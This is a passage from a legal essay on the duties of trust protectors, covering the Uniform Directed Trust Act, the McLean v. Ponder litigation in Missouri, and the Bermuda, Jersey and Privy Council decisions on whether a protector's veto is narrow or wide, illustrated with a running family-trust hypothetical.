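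The exclusion also gives Helen a way round section 8. If her duty of loyalty stops her from amending the trust to favour a relative, she can look for a trustee who will favour that relative. The new trustee would owe the full duties of a trustee, however, so the beneficiaries could sue it. They could also challenge a corrupt bargain between Helen and the trustee as a fraud on a power. These remedies protect them from outright favouritism, but not from a protector who chooses a trustee carelessly.

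The remaining exclusion covers non-fiduciary powers of appointment. Section 5 presumes that a non-trustee's power to choose who receives trust property is non-fiduciary, and so outside the Act, unless the document says otherwise. But the comments list a power to modify a trust among the powers that the Act covers. A protector's power to cut a daughter's share from a half to a tenth could fit either description. The protector owes a trustee's duties if it is a power to modify, but may owe almost none if it is a power of appointment. A drafter can avoid the argument by stating that the protector holds the power as a fiduciary, so that the exclusion doesn't apply.

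A protector who is also a beneficiary is still subject to the Act when her power affects other people. The drafters worried that a settlor could otherwise free a director from every duty by giving her a token interest in the trust. They also wanted to change the result of *Vena v. Vena*, in which an Illinois court refused to enforce a clause that let a majority of the beneficiaries release the trustee from liability. The court objected that the minority had no recourse against the majority for an abusive release. Under the Act, the majority would owe the minority a fiduciary duty, so a court would have less reason to strike the clause down. Even a strong believer in settlor freedom should accept this argument for duties, because judges may be more willing to uphold an unusual power if its holder has to answer for using it.

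The Act governs decisions made after it takes effect, even in older trusts. It applies to trusts administered in the enacting state, so a protector who moves a trust can change her own duties. If Helen moved Ruth's trust from Maine to Arizona, she might go from having a trustee's duties to having hardly any. But the Act treats the power to move a trust as a power of direction, so in Maine she would have to make that decision loyally, and escaping liability would be a very bad reason for the move.

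### How Delaware differs

Delaware's older statute was one of the drafters' main models. They followed its rule that a trustee is liable for obeying a direction only if doing so would be wilful misconduct, which roughly means deliberate wrongdoing. They did not follow its rule for protectors, which presumes that a protector is a fiduciary but lets the settlor provide that the protector acts "in a nonfiduciary capacity".

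In September 2017, in a case about the Ronald J. Mount 2012 Irrevocable Dynasty Trust, the Delaware Court of Chancery enforced a clause that made a trust director's role non-fiduciary, and dismissed a complaint against the director for that reason. Rounds notes that this protector had expansive powers in *A trust protector with expansive non-fiduciary powers renders the arrangement a pseudo-trust*.

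Morley and Sitkoff find an odd result in the Delaware statute, which can free the director who makes a decision from fiduciary duty while still holding the trustee who only carries it out liable for wilful misconduct. Suppose a non-fiduciary director tells the trustee to sell a $1 million house to the director's husband for $600,000. The beneficiaries can recover the $400,000 loss from the trustee only if they prove wilful misconduct. To recover it from the director, who may be harder to hold liable, they would need a ground other than breach of fiduciary duty, such as fraud on a power.

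Read literally, Delaware's statute would also impose fiduciary duties on some people it was probably never meant to cover. One is a widow whose husband gave her the right to choose which of their descendants inherits. Another is a settlor who gives instructions about her own revocable trust. The Uniform Act has exclusions for both cases.

Even states that enact the Uniform Act adjust it to compete for trust business, according to Greenleaf Trust's *Directed Trusts*. Morley and Sitkoff expected this, and point out that a state could make the director's duties a default rule with a few small changes and keep the rest of the Act.

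### Why a protector should owe duties

Morley and Sitkoff think it self-evident that the person who holds a power is in the best position to bear responsibility for it. That responsibility matters more in a directed trust because the law has already relieved the trustee of most responsibility for the protector's decisions. In some states, including Alaska and Nevada, the trustee has no liability for obeying a direction if the statute is read literally. If the protector also owes no duties, a beneficiary who has lost money may have nobody to recover it from.

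Rounds calls such an arrangement a "pseudo-trust" and doubts that it is a trust in any real sense, because he considers accountability essential to one. His view seems too strong if the trustee still has real duties over most of the property and the protector has only one narrow power. It is much more convincing when the protector can replace the trustee, rewrite the terms and change who benefits.

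According to the publisher's description of his practice manual on protectors, Bove doubts that personal powers make sense for them and would let a settlor reduce a protector's liability but not abolish it.

Ausness also wants the law to impose duties of good faith, loyalty, impartiality and independence. For Helen, impartiality would mean not sacrificing the youngest descendants to please the ones she knows, and independence would mean making up her own mind. But Ausness would let settlors modify these duties in the trust's wording, which puts him closer to Delaware than Bove is. His approach would mostly protect settlors who never thought about the question, and would do less for beneficiaries whose settlor decided they should have no protection.

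### Why the settlor should decide

Defenders of settlor freedom start from the fact that the money belonged to the settlor. Ruth owed Ben nothing. She could have left all $10 million to Helen and hoped that Helen would pay for his degree. Nobody doubts that she could also have given Helen a non-fiduciary power to choose which descendants would receive it. It is hard to see why she should not be able to give Helen a much smaller personal power to adjust a spending limit.

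The Uniform Act's drafters took this argument seriously. They concluded that, whatever the merits of the opposite view, history had settled that settlors may grant non-fiduciary powers of appointment. This makes their treatment of other powers look a little inconsistent, because a friend who can amend a clause about investments must act like a trustee, while a friend who can give the whole fund to one child may owe no duty.

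There is a partial answer to this. The holder of a power of appointment chooses who gets property, while a protector often helps run a trust that lasts for decades, so the beneficiaries keep depending on her decisions. They cannot bargain with her or leave. Ruth was free to give Ben nothing, but once she promised him the protection of a trust, it is reasonable to ask her to leave some of that protection in place.

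Another argument concerns the protector's purpose. Stetson University's conference slides on protectors quote a law review article by Philip Ruce, who describes a protector as a "living embodiment" of the settlor and "at its core, an agent". If Helen stands in for Ruth, a duty to treat every beneficiary impartially might stop her from doing what Ruth wanted. A settlor might choose a blunt old friend as protector because she will ignore a threatening letter from the beneficiaries' lawyers. But agents owe fiduciary duties too, so calling Helen an agent does not free her from them. She would owe those duties to Ruth, her principal, who is dead, so they would have no practical effect unless someone else could enforce them.

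Sterk's 2006 article, *Trust Protectors, Agency Costs, and Fiduciary Duty*, offers a better way to decide between these positions. Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, had already applied economic ideas about agents to trusts. An agency cost is what a person loses because someone acting for her has interests of his own, plus what she spends on watching him. Sterk observes that a settlor may appoint a protector to reduce these costs, for example by watching the trustee, but the protector creates new ones. He thinks the right duties may therefore depend on why the settlor appointed the protector and which powers the protector received.

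To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the adviser who invests Ruth's fund charges $100,000 a year. Helen, who is paid $10,000 a year, replaces him with one who charges $70,000, which saves the family $20,000 a year after her fee. But the new adviser would have worked for $50,000 and is secretly passing the other $20,000 to Helen. This side deal costs the family as much as she saves it. If Helen owed a fiduciary duty, a court could make her hand over the secret payments.

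Duties also cost money. If Helen needs insurance and legal advice before she will accept them, and her fee rises to $25,000, she saves the family only $5,000 if she is honest. The higher fee may still be worth paying when her power could cost the family millions, but not when she only confirms once a year that a student is enrolled. A duty to avoid bad faith costs an honest protector much less than a duty to show that every decision was prudent, so the case for a minimum duty is stronger than the case for all of a trustee's duties.

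Miller, in *Regularizing the Trust Protector*, also questions broad proposals to make protectors fiduciaries. He would decide each case on the facts of the mandate and what the protector is there to do. This fits the variety of protectors better than a single label, but it has a serious practical drawback, because Helen needs to know her duties before she acts and might learn them from a judge years later. The Uniform Act fixes the duty in advance and lets the court adjust how it applies, which gives some of the same flexibility.

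### Two tests from offshore courts

Courts on small islands considered the question well before most American legislatures did. In the early 1990s, the Isle of Man court commented in *Rawcliffe v Steele* that a protector must consider in good faith how to use his powers from the beneficiaries' point of view. That is a fiduciary's duty, so the comment supports Bove and Ausness's position, at least as a starting point when the trust document is silent. It does not settle what happens when the settlor has expressly disclaimed the duty.

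A later Manx decision, *Mazzoleni v Summerhill Trust Company (Isle of Man) Ltd* (Law Journals, 2021), took the same approach. The trustee had a fiduciary power to appoint a new protector, but seems to have considered the need for one only in connection with giving beneficiaries financial information. The court called this an error because the protector's powers existed to ensure that the trustees used theirs properly. The trustee also could not rely on keeping peace in the wider family if that meant weighing the interests of non-beneficiaries.

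The Bermuda courts dealt with an express disclaimer of fiduciary duty in *Re an Application for Information about a Trust*. The applicant owned a fixed 35% interest in a very valuable trust. The protector was the trust's principal beneficiary, and the two were on bad terms. Clause 9.2 of the trust deed barred the trustee from giving a beneficiary financial information without the protector's consent. The Supreme Court of Bermuda (2013) described the power to consent as non-fiduciary and the protector's decision as open to challenge only for fraud or dishonesty.

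The beneficiary applied to the court against the trustee in December 2011 and added the protector a few weeks later. In March 2013 the Chief Justice ruled in the beneficiary's favour and ordered the trustee to produce the accounts and related documents, with safeguards to keep them confidential and limits on how the beneficiary could use them. The protector appealed, but the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling, according to Mondaq's *Following in the Footsteps of Schmidt*. The court announced its decision on 18 November 2013, and *In the Matter of a Trust* (Evans, 2014) gave the reasons the following February.

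The deed protected the protector's decision about as fully as a drafter could, but the beneficiary still got the accounts. The Chief Justice's preliminary view was that the clause restricted what the trustee could hand over on its own and did not try to remove the court's jurisdiction to hear a beneficiary's request. On that view, a judge could give effect to the clause in ordinary cases and still order disclosure when the trust could not be properly supervised without it.

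The case falls short of turning a non-fiduciary protector into a fiduciary. The order bound the trustee and did not require the protector to pay the beneficiary anything. The facts were also unusually favourable to the applicant, who owned more than a third of the fund and could not check what the trustee was doing with it. A court might be less willing to interfere with a personal power to change the governing law or add a stepchild as a beneficiary.

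But the case is evidence against the view that the right wording can put a protector beyond a court's reach. *Trust Protectors: Powers, Capacity, and Selection*, an American article from 2012, had similarly warned that US courts may impose fiduciary duties whatever the document provides. *Mount* shows that a Delaware court will respect the wording when a statute expressly allows it. Without such a statute, a settlor can probably shield the protector from paying for mistakes, but can be much less sure that the protector's decision will stand.

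The Bermuda decision later influenced a separate dispute about how far a protector may second-guess a trustee. Gloster (2023), in *In the Matter of the X Trusts*, records that the trial judge gave it particular weight on that question. The dispute ended in the Privy Council's 2026 judgment, in which Briggs and Richards were dealing with fiduciary protectors, so the judgment did not test what effect a disclaimer has.

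## Is a protector liable for doing nothing?

A protector who holds a fiduciary power can be liable for failing to use it, but a failure to act is harder to prove than a bad decision. When Helen cuts Ben's limit, the document she signs shows what she did, and Ben can easily calculate his loss. If she instead fails to dismiss a wasteful trustee, he has to show that she should have acted, when, and how much money her inaction cost. In Missouri, a badly injured man's mother spent nine years suing his protector and lost because she could not prove what the inaction had cost.

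### The trustees that the protector chose

A car accident in 1996 left Robert McLean, aged 24, quadriplegic. His lawyer, Patrick Davis, referred him to another lawyer, J. Michael Ponder, who won him a settlement that Bove, in *The Trust Protector in the US*, puts at about $1.7 million. Robert's grandmother set up a special needs trust for the money in March 1999, so that he could keep his public benefits, and the trust document named Ponder as protector.

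The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Robert T. McLean v. Patrick Davis* (2009) reproduces the clause that created Ponder's role as trust protector. He could remove any trustee, appoint a replacement, and resign after choosing his own successor. He held this authority "in a fiduciary capacity" but would not be liable for "any action taken in good faith".

The original trustees resigned in May 1999, and Ponder replaced them with Davis, Davis's law firm and Daniel Rau. The new trustees had referred clients to Ponder over the years, and Ponder had shared the resulting fees with Davis and his firm. If the new trustees managed the trust badly, Ponder would have to remove people who sent him work.

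The trust was supposed to support Robert for the rest of his life, an estimated 27 years according to Bove, who says the trustees' spending bankrupted it in 18 months. Davis and Ponder both resigned in July 2001, after Ponder had named their successors. Robert's mother, Linda, became a trustee a year later, and in August 2004 she sued everyone who had served as successor trustee or protector. She alleged that Ponder had failed to monitor the spending, failed to stop the trustees, and put his loyalty to them ahead of Robert. According to her petition, Robert and his lawyer had warned Ponder about the spending in the summer of 2000.

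### Why the 2009 court sent the case back

Ponder replied that he had no duty to supervise or remove the trustees. The trial court ruled for him in 2005 without a trial, and the other defendants later settled. In January 2009 the Court of Appeals reversed the trial court's ruling.

A defendant who wants to win without a trial has to show that the undisputed facts defeat the claim. Ponder's six short paragraphs of undisputed facts covered the accident, the settlement, the trust and his appointment, but not what he knew about the spending or what he did about it. The appeal judges held that Linda had stated a claim for breach of fiduciary duty and that the facts about a breach were still in dispute. They told the trial court to work out what duties Ponder owed, and to whom.

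The decision was cautious. No reported Missouri case had dealt with a protector's duties, and the judges expressly left open whether Linda could prove the scope of Ponder's duties or a breach of them. According to Bove, they even wondered whom Ponder owed his duty to, because the clause did not specify who or what he was to protect. Bove thinks the answer is obviously the beneficiaries, and he is surely right here, since this trust had only one beneficiary. The case is a guide to an older statute, because the 2013 Missouri Revised Statutes contain a rewritten section defining trust protectors.

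### What the trial court decided about duty

In October 2011, a few days before the jury trial, the trial judge set out Ponder's duties. The trust document gave Ponder power to remove the trustees but not to supervise them, so the judge concluded that he "had no obligation to monitor the activities of the Trustee". But the judge did not think Ponder could "simply ignore conduct of a Trustee which threatened the purposes of the trust". If Ponder had learned of such conduct, he might have had a duty to remove the trustees.

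Bove calls this ruling "extremely insightful and correct" but questions the part about monitoring. A fiduciary has to consider from time to time whether to use a power, and a protector can hardly consider removing a trustee without looking at what the trustee has been doing. Linda's side had hired Bove as an expert, and the judge had excluded his evidence on Ponder's duties, so he was not a neutral observer. His argument is still good, but it supports requiring Ponder only to look at the accounts occasionally, not to check every payment.

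### Why the protector won in 2013

Linda's lawyers presented their evidence over three days, and the judge then ended the trial without asking Ponder to present his. In *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. Ponder* (2013), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld that decision because the jury had seen no evidence that Ponder's alleged failure had caused the trust any loss.

In their appeal brief, the family valued the fund at about $1.02 million in August 1999 and roughly $180,000 in 2002. They listed $291,767 for unnecessary adaptations to the house, $147,809 for electronics, and $50,000 for a fence that should have cost no more than $18,000. These were the family's claims, not findings by the court, and the evidence about the losses is not entirely consistent. The family's expert witness, Hardy Menees, said that the trustees had spent 22% of the fund in the last quarter of 1999, or about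 $225,000 if the fund was still worth $1.02 million. The trial judge recalled evidence of a drop of perhaps $450,000 in three months.

But the figures did not show how much Ponder could have saved. Menees thought that Ponder should have removed the trustees in December 1999, and cited letters in which Ponder had discussed doing so. By then the trustees had already spent the 22%, and Menees accepted that this was before anyone asked Ponder to remove them. No witness said that a new trustee could have recovered the money. More than two thirds of the spending on electronics also came before the end of December. For later spending, the family had to identify payments that a better trustee would not have made, and Menees accepted that Robert would have had expenses under any trustee.

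If the family had proved, for example, that the trustees bought the fence after December 1999 and that a careful trustee would have paid $18,000 for it, the jury could have put that part of the loss at $32,000. The trial judge repeatedly asked the family's lawyer for a dollar figure of this kind, but the lawyer said a precise one was impossible. An estimate might have been enough, but the jury needed evidence to base it on.

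The family might have done better to argue that Ponder's duty arose only when someone warned him, because the claim would then have covered losses he had a chance to prevent. The petition dated that warning to the summer of 2000 and alleged that more than $500,000 was left at the time, over $320,000 more than the $180,000 given in the brief. The claim would have been smaller, since some of the difference would have paid for Robert's care and Ponder was not responsible for spending after he left office in July 2001.

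The Missouri Court of Appeals found no proof of loss, so it treated the family's arguments about the standard of care, the breach and bad faith as moot. It therefore never reviewed the trial judge's view that Ponder had no duty to monitor, or decided how far the good-faith clause protected him. The clause covered "any action", but Linda complained that he had failed to act. A drafter who wants such a clause to cover inaction should mention failures to act as well.

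Robert's own claims had dropped out because only the trust had brought the 2009 appeal, so the judge told the jury to disregard evidence that the trustees had refused to let Robert return to his house. If a protector's inaction causes a beneficiary distress or other non-financial harm, the beneficiary needs to bring a claim personally, because the trust itself does not suffer that harm.

*McLean* should not reassure passive protectors much. The appeal judges complained that the family's brief was full of errors and incomplete sentences, and they refused to search an 875-page transcript for evidence that the brief had failed to identify. A better-prepared family might have won on similar facts.

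A family that goes to court sooner can ask for the protector's removal, which may not require proving a loss. Mondaq's *Clarity on the Scope of a Trust Protector's Responsibilities* describes a case in which the court criticised a protector for being ready to leave the proceeds of a large portfolio with a bank in the trustees' own group. The test for removal was whether keeping the protector in office would harm the running of the trust.

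### How much should a protector have to watch?

A power to remove a bad trustee is of little use if its holder never checks what the trustee is doing. Robert depended on other people to notice the spending, and in 2001 a court found him legally incompetent. If a protector's duty begins only when he learns of misconduct, he has a reason not to read the accounts, because reading them could expose him to liability he would otherwise avoid.

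But a full duty to monitor would make the protector a second trustee. Suppose a protector charges $2,000 a year to read the annual accounts, or $15,000 a year to check every payment with an accountant's help. The extra $13,000 is 1.3% of a $1 million fund every year, for work the trustee should already be doing. It would be only 0.13% of Ruth's $10 million fund, so a large trust can more easily afford this checking.

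A duty to monitor would give candidates another reason to fear a lawsuit. *Who's the Boss*, by Ferges, Dibble and colleagues, describes how people and companies hesitate to become trustees of trusts with unusual assets, partly because of possible claims. In Texas, a settlor could avoid this problem by specifying that a protector with a role as limited as Ponder's is not a fiduciary. Slides from UTCLE, a legal education programme at the University of Texas, call the option "very useful in a special needs trust". It would make a protector easier to find for someone like Robert. But a severely disabled beneficiary may be the person who most needs a protector with a duty to act.

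### How the Uniform Directed Trust Act divides the work

The Uniform Directed Trust Act gives a trust director a trustee's duties, so a director who wrongly fails to order a sale is as liable as a trustee who wrongly fails to sell. The director and trustee do not have to monitor each other unless the settlor requires it, but they must share any information reasonably related to both their jobs.

Suppose Ruth's trust owns an office building worth $2 million, and Helen has the power to tell the trustee when to sell it. In January the main tenant writes to the trustee that it plans to leave. The trustee files the letter, assuming that Helen is monitoring the building because she makes the investment decisions. Helen assumes that the trustee, which collects the rent, will call her if anything goes wrong. Eighteen months later the building is half empty and worth $1.2 million. Helen could have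 sold it for $1.8 million soon after the letter arrived, so the delay has cost the beneficiaries $600,000.

The trustee had no duty to check whether Helen was doing her job or to tell her that it would have sold the building. But it should have sent her the letter, which was relevant to both its rent collection and her power of sale. It could presumably be liable for that failure under the ordinary rules for trustees.

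Helen may be liable as well. A prudent trustee with sole charge of the building would probably have reviewed it at least once in eighteen months, since it made up a fifth of the original fund. Her position would be better if she had asked about the tenants and the trustee had wrongly told her they were all staying. The Act generally protects a director who relies on information from the trustee.

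Now suppose the trustee forwards the letter and Helen tells it to keep the building. The Act requires the trustee to take reasonable action to comply. Morley and Sitkoff explain that this means carrying out the decision competently, not judging whether the decision is reasonable. Under the Act's wilful misconduct rule, the trustee is not liable for obeying a decision it merely thinks is mistaken. But if the trustee knows that Helen is keeping the building so her nephew can go on stealing the rent, it should refuse.

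This lets a trustee see a bad investment decision being carried out and not warn the family. The justification is that a trustee with a duty to warn would have to repeat Helen's analysis to know when to give a warning, and the beneficiaries would pay for both. The Act also lets a trustee volunteer a warning without taking on a duty to keep giving them. Otherwise, a nervous trustee might decide it was safer to say nothing. The trustee still has a general duty of disclosure, so the beneficiaries can find out how the trust is doing. Chambers quotes another American statute under which a directed trustee has no duty to monitor unless the trust's terms provide for one.

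The Act would not have settled the case against Ponder, because it excludes powers to appoint and remove trustees, which were the only powers he had over the trust's management. His critics would still have needed the trust document's statement that he was a fiduciary, and a judge willing to decide what that required of him.

### What the settlor can write into the document

Bove advises settlors who want a protector to monitor the trustee to say so in the trust document. A simple clause would require the protector to read the accounts once a year and record a decision about whether to keep the trustee. This takes little work, and if the protector skips a review, the beneficiaries can easily prove it. An annual review suits a trust like Ruth's, where spending is fairly predictable, but it might have been too slow for Robert, because a trustee who spends 22% of the original fund every quarter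 will empty it in less than fourteen months.

Automatic reports work faster. The document could require the trustee to send the protector a statement every quarter, and to report immediately if spending in any quarter passes 5% of the fund. In Robert's trust that limit would have been about $51,000, and the trustees would have passed it well before they had spent 22%. A report also helps prove when the protector learned of a problem. But a dishonest trustee may leave things out, so it is better to have the bank send the statements directly. The settlor also has to require the protector to consider removing the trustee after a bad report, or the protector may not act on it.

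Alternatively, the document can state that the protector has no duty to monitor anyone. This makes the job cheaper and easier to fill, and it works reasonably well if the beneficiaries are adults who can read the accounts themselves. But they need to know about the clause, or they may assume that the protector is watching. The settlor should also require the protector to consider any written complaint, so that the protector cannot use the clause as an excuse to ignore known waste.

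Automatic reports seem best for a beneficiary in Robert's position. A relative such as Linda should also receive copies, because a protector who gets work from the trustees may not want to act on what he reads.

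## Who decides when the protector and the trustee disagree?

A protector whose consent a trustee needs can usually block a decision, even one that a sensible trustee could make. The Privy Council decided this in March 2026 for fiduciary protectors whose trust documents do not specify how to use a veto. Such a protector cannot substitute a different proposal. If neither side gives way, the trustee's proposal does not go ahead, and it is unclear how far a court could step in.

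Suppose the trustee of Ruth's education trust may exceed the $40,000 yearly limit if Helen consents in writing. Ruth's granddaughter Maya wins a place at medical school, and the trustee proposes to pay $90,000 a year for four years, a total of $200,000 more than the limit allows. The trustee has checked the accounts and consulted the family. Helen thinks Maya could borrow part of the money and that the fund should keep more for the youngest descendants. A reasonable trustee could take either view.

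If Helen has what lawyers call the Narrow Role, she checks only whether the proposal is lawful, which includes whether a reasonable, properly informed trustee could have made it. This proposal meets that test, so she must consent. If she has the Wider Role, she may also judge the merits herself and refuse.

### A plan to divide a family's trusts

*A and 6 others v C and 13 others* concerned the family whose trustees ran Operation Protector in the 1990s. By the time of the dispute, more than 70 trusts held property worth billions of pounds for two branches of the family, A's and B's. The trustees needed the protectors' written consent to pay out capital, and to sell or vote the trusts' shares in a company the judges call OpCo.

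In 2017 the trustees proposed dividing everything between the branches, starting from two thirds for A's and one third for B's. The protectors were unwilling to consent, and Briggs and Richards list three concerns. The protectors did not know whether the trustees could later reverse the division. They feared that the OpCo shares would lose value unless the new owners agreed to coordinate their votes and offer shares to each other before selling to outsiders. They also thought the split was unfair.

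In October 2020 the Supreme Court of Bermuda let the trustees develop the plan, a kind of approval lawyers call a blessing. The court checks that the trustee acted in good faith, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a reasonable trustee could make, even if it was not the best one. The protectors still held their veto, so in January 2021 the trustees asked the court what role the protectors had. A's branch argued for the Narrow Role and B's for the Wider Role, while the trustees and protectors stayed neutral.

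### Why the Bermuda courts chose the Narrow Role

Kawaley (2021), the trial judge in *In the Matter of the X Trusts*, accepted that the documents, read literally, gave the protectors a veto. But he concluded from the documents as a whole that the trustees were to make the decisions and the protectors were to see that they did so properly. The protectors could waive their power, and joint protectors lost it on any matter on which they disagreed. Most of the documents indemnified the trustees against liability but not the protectors, and he doubted that professionals would take on such large decisions without an indemnity.

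Kawaley thought the Narrow Role still mattered. A protector could test the trustees' plans and suggest alternatives, and the trustees would have good reason to listen, to avoid going to court. An English judge had decided in 2020, in *PTNZ v AS*, that a protector's veto was more than a power of review, but Kawaley gave that decision little weight, partly because no party there had really argued the opposite.

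The Court of Appeal agreed with him in February 2023. Gloster based her judgment mainly on the trustees' "paramount substantive role" in running the trusts. She imagined trustees who want to give capital to one beneficiary, M, and protectors who think that another, N, should also receive some. Both views are reasonable. If the protectors refuse consent, nobody gets anything, and the protectors have in effect made that decision.

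Another of Gloster's examples is close to Maya's case. The trustees want to pay for a young woman's degree. They know that the settlor thought university would be a waste for her and that she has behaved irresponsibly, but they are now confident enough in her plans. Gloster found it very surprising that protectors could stop the payment after the trustees had properly weighed all this. She thought the Wider Role would duplicate work at best and invite deadlock at worst.

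The complaint about duplication is partly fair. Helen would have to study figures the trustee had already studied, probably at the fund's expense. But Ruth may have required Helen's consent because she wanted a second opinion on large payments.

### Why Jersey chose the Wider Role

The Royal Court of Jersey took the opposite view in 2021, in another judgment on the Piedmont and Riviera trusts. The 93-year-old protector who chose Kairos had resigned, and the court had appointed a professional company to replace him. In November 2019 the trustees proposed to distribute all the assets among the family. According to Appleby's *In pursuit of protection*, the trustees would not give the new protector their detailed reasons, and the protector refused to consent. It accepted revised proposals in 2021, but some beneficiaries challenged its conduct and argued that it had only the Narrow Role.

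Sir Michael Birt, an experienced trusts judge, disagreed. Settlors often appoint an old friend or adviser whose judgment they trust. If the protector's job were only to check that a decision was rational, a lawyer would be a better choice, and the role would be almost redundant because a court makes the same check when it blesses a decision. Birt gave the example of a trustee who wants to pay a large sum to a young grandchild. A court would be unlikely to call the payment irrational, but a settlor might well want a protector to prevent it.

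But Birt did not treat the protector as a second trustee. A protector should often consent to a payment that benefits someone even if he would have preferred a different one. He must not dictate the trustee's decision by announcing that he will approve only one. The two should discuss the protector's concerns, and the trustee may change the proposal to meet them. The court also held that the principles on giving documents to an incoming trustee applied to a protector deciding whether to consent.

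These limits partly address Gloster's worry about M and N. Protectors who demanded a payment to N as a condition of their consent would be misusing their veto. But protectors could still refuse consent because they thought a payment to M alone was unfair, and the trustees might then offer N something anyway.

Birt had already circulated his draft when he learned of Kawaley's decision, and it did not change his mind. Gloster later held that Birt was wrong, which left the Bermuda and Jersey courts in open disagreement.

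### How the Privy Council decided

All five Privy Council judges disagreed with the Bermuda courts. Briggs and Richards wrote that the parties had framed the question badly by assuming the settlor must have had one of the two roles in mind. The judges instead asked "what if any constraints" the trust document imposed on the protectors, taking account of its context and the general law.

This put the burden on A's branch to find a limit. A person whose consent is required is ordinarily free to refuse. The judges gave the example of a tenant who needs the landlord's consent to keep a pet. Unless the lease or a statute requires the landlord to be reasonable, the landlord can refuse, subject perhaps to a duty of good faith.

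The judges found no express limit in the trust documents, and the word "protector" did not imply one, since a protector can protect a family from lawful decisions that stray too far from its expectations as well as from unlawful ones. The judges treated the documents' silence as deliberate, because a settlor may prefer a fiduciary's good sense to a set of rules. They also refused to imply a term creating the Narrow Role. The trusts could work without one, and the term could hardly be so obvious that it went without saying, since experienced judges had disagreed about it.

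Brian Green, the barrister for A's branch, argued that the protectors' fiduciary duties limited them to the Narrow Role. He said that beneficiaries are entitled only to lawful decisions by trustees, so the protectors had nothing more to protect. He also said that protectors owe their duties to the beneficiaries as a whole, and so cannot weigh the merits of paying one rather than another. But he accepted that a settlor could expressly give protectors the Wider Role, which would be impossible if either argument were right. The judges held that a fiduciary's duties depend on the job he has agreed to do.

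The judges then checked their reading against the rest of the document, and three features supported it:

- The protectors could waive the need for their consent, or give up the power for good. It would be odd to appoint someone to check that the trustees obey the law and then let that person stop checking.
- If joint protectors disagreed, the trustees could go ahead after consulting each of them. That makes sense when protectors disagree about whether a plan is wise, but much less sense when one of them thinks it is unlawful.
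- The trustees needed consent only for capital payments and for dealing with or voting OpCo and other designated shares. A family might well want a second opinion on these important decisions, but a check on legality would be useful for every decision.

The Bermuda judges had drawn the opposite conclusion from the waiver and joint-protector clauses, reasoning that a power that lapses so easily must be minor. The Privy Council's reading is more convincing, but the clauses are not decisive. Trustees who carried out an unlawful plan would still be liable to the beneficiaries, so a settlor might have been content to let the protectors' check lapse. The argument from silence is the main support for the Privy Council's conclusion, and a document without these clauses would probably get the same reading.

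The judges' answer on cost is weaker. They pointed out that A's branch had no evidence of how the Wider Role works in practice, and that any extra expense would be small for trusts of this size. The point about size does not help a family with a $1 million fund. Macfarlanes' *The role of the protector* predicts that many trusts will need to amend or remove their protectors' powers because the Wider Role costs more than it is worth. Macfarlanes acted for the losing side, but its concern about smaller trusts is reasonable.

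### What a fiduciary protector still may not do

The usual fiduciary limits still apply to a protector with the Wider Role. The protector may not profit from the role, have a conflict of interest or, as in *Grand View v Wong*, act for an improper purpose. Briggs and Richards add that the protector may not put the settlor's interests ahead of the beneficiaries'. Paid professionals will probably also owe a duty of reasonable care and skill.

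The proper purpose rule also stops protectors from using a veto on one matter to get their way on another. Helen could not, for example, block Maya's fees to make the trustee hire Helen's preferred investment adviser.

The judgment gives much less guidance on how to reach a decision. Macfarlanes asks whether a protector must repeat the trustee's whole analysis, whether she may consent only to the decision she would have made herself, and when seeking common ground becomes holding the trustee to ransom. Birt answered some of these questions in *Piedmont*. The Privy Council quoted his answer at length but did not expressly adopt all of it. Helen would still be wise to follow it by asking whether the trustee's proposal is bad enough to stop, rather than whether she can think of a better one.

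### How far the ruling reaches

The judges were interpreting documents, so a settlor can still choose the Narrow Role or something in between. Walkers' *Consent as control* (2026) advises a settlor who wants the Narrow Role to say so in "clear and unequivocal terms". Ruth could write, for example, that Helen "must consent unless she reasonably believes that the proposal would be a breach of trust".

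The ruling will still affect many existing trusts, because everyone in the case accepted that the consent clauses were standard. It also matters outside Bermuda. Carey Olsen notes that Guernsey's Royal Court declined to settle the question in 2025, in a case about the Billevese Trust, and thinks the court might have followed Jersey if it had needed to decide. DQ's *Trust Protectors After the Privy Council*, which considers the effect on the Isle of Man, describes the Wider Role as the default.

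The case concerned only vetoes held by fiduciaries. A protector with a personal veto would have the same freedom to judge the merits, without the duty of loyalty. Macfarlanes says some families reacted to the judgment by wanting to make their protectors' powers personal, but warns that there may then be nothing anyone can do if a protector uses the power improperly.

The Privy Council held only that the protectors could judge the merits of the plan to divide the trusts. It did not decide whether they were right about the plan.

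### Why a veto is different from a power to amend

If Helen vetoes the extra money for Maya, the trust stays as Ruth wrote it, and the trustee can still pay $40,000 a year. Helen cannot raise the limit to $60,000 or give the money to another student. She can act only after the trustee makes a proposal. *In the Matter of the Representation of Summit Services Limited* (Binnington, 2024) explains that without a decision by the trustee, a protector has nothing to consent to. If Helen had a power to amend, she could change the limit for every student on her own initiative, and the trustee would have to follow the new terms.

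A mistaken veto is therefore usually easier to correct than a mistaken amendment, because the trustee can ask again next year. It is also much less likely to defeat the trust's purpose, which is the main danger with an amendment. Protectors should not take the 2026 judgment to mean that they can amend as they like when the document is silent. A court reviewing an amendment could also ask what limits the document imposes, but it would still start from the strong presumption against altering a trust's purpose.

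But a veto can be just as final when a decision has a deadline, because the protector can settle the matter by refusing consent until the date passes. Macfarlanes gives the examples of a change that has to happen before the end of the tax year and a vote at a shareholders' meeting.

### A deadlock in Jersey

The *Summit Services* case shows how a trustee can win in court and still be unable to act. Four Jersey trusts held about £75 million in London property and cash. The trustee had largely finished dividing the assets among the settlor's descendants, except for one branch consisting of a daughter, K, her two brothers and their families.

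Their father wanted K's family to receive a fixed £1.8 million, which he estimated was about a tenth of the branch's share. By that estimate, an equal third would have been about £6 million. The trustee chose equal thirds, but the protector, a company run by the sons of the settlor's banking adviser, refused to consent.

In October 2024 the Royal Court blessed the trustee's decision. The trustee had also suggested that the judges direct the protector to consent or break the deadlock, but they declined because it had not formally applied for such an order. The trustee still lacked the consent it needed to carry out the division.

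The note of the protector's meeting recorded "marginally more factors" in favour of an uneven split and concluded that the trustee should divide the assets unevenly. The judges thought that the protector had behaved like a co-trustee, making the decision afresh instead of reviewing the trustee's decision. They did not choose between the Narrow and Wider Roles. The 2026 ruling would let this protector consider the merits, but under Birt's approach a marginal preference would still be a poor reason for a veto.

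### What happens if Helen says no

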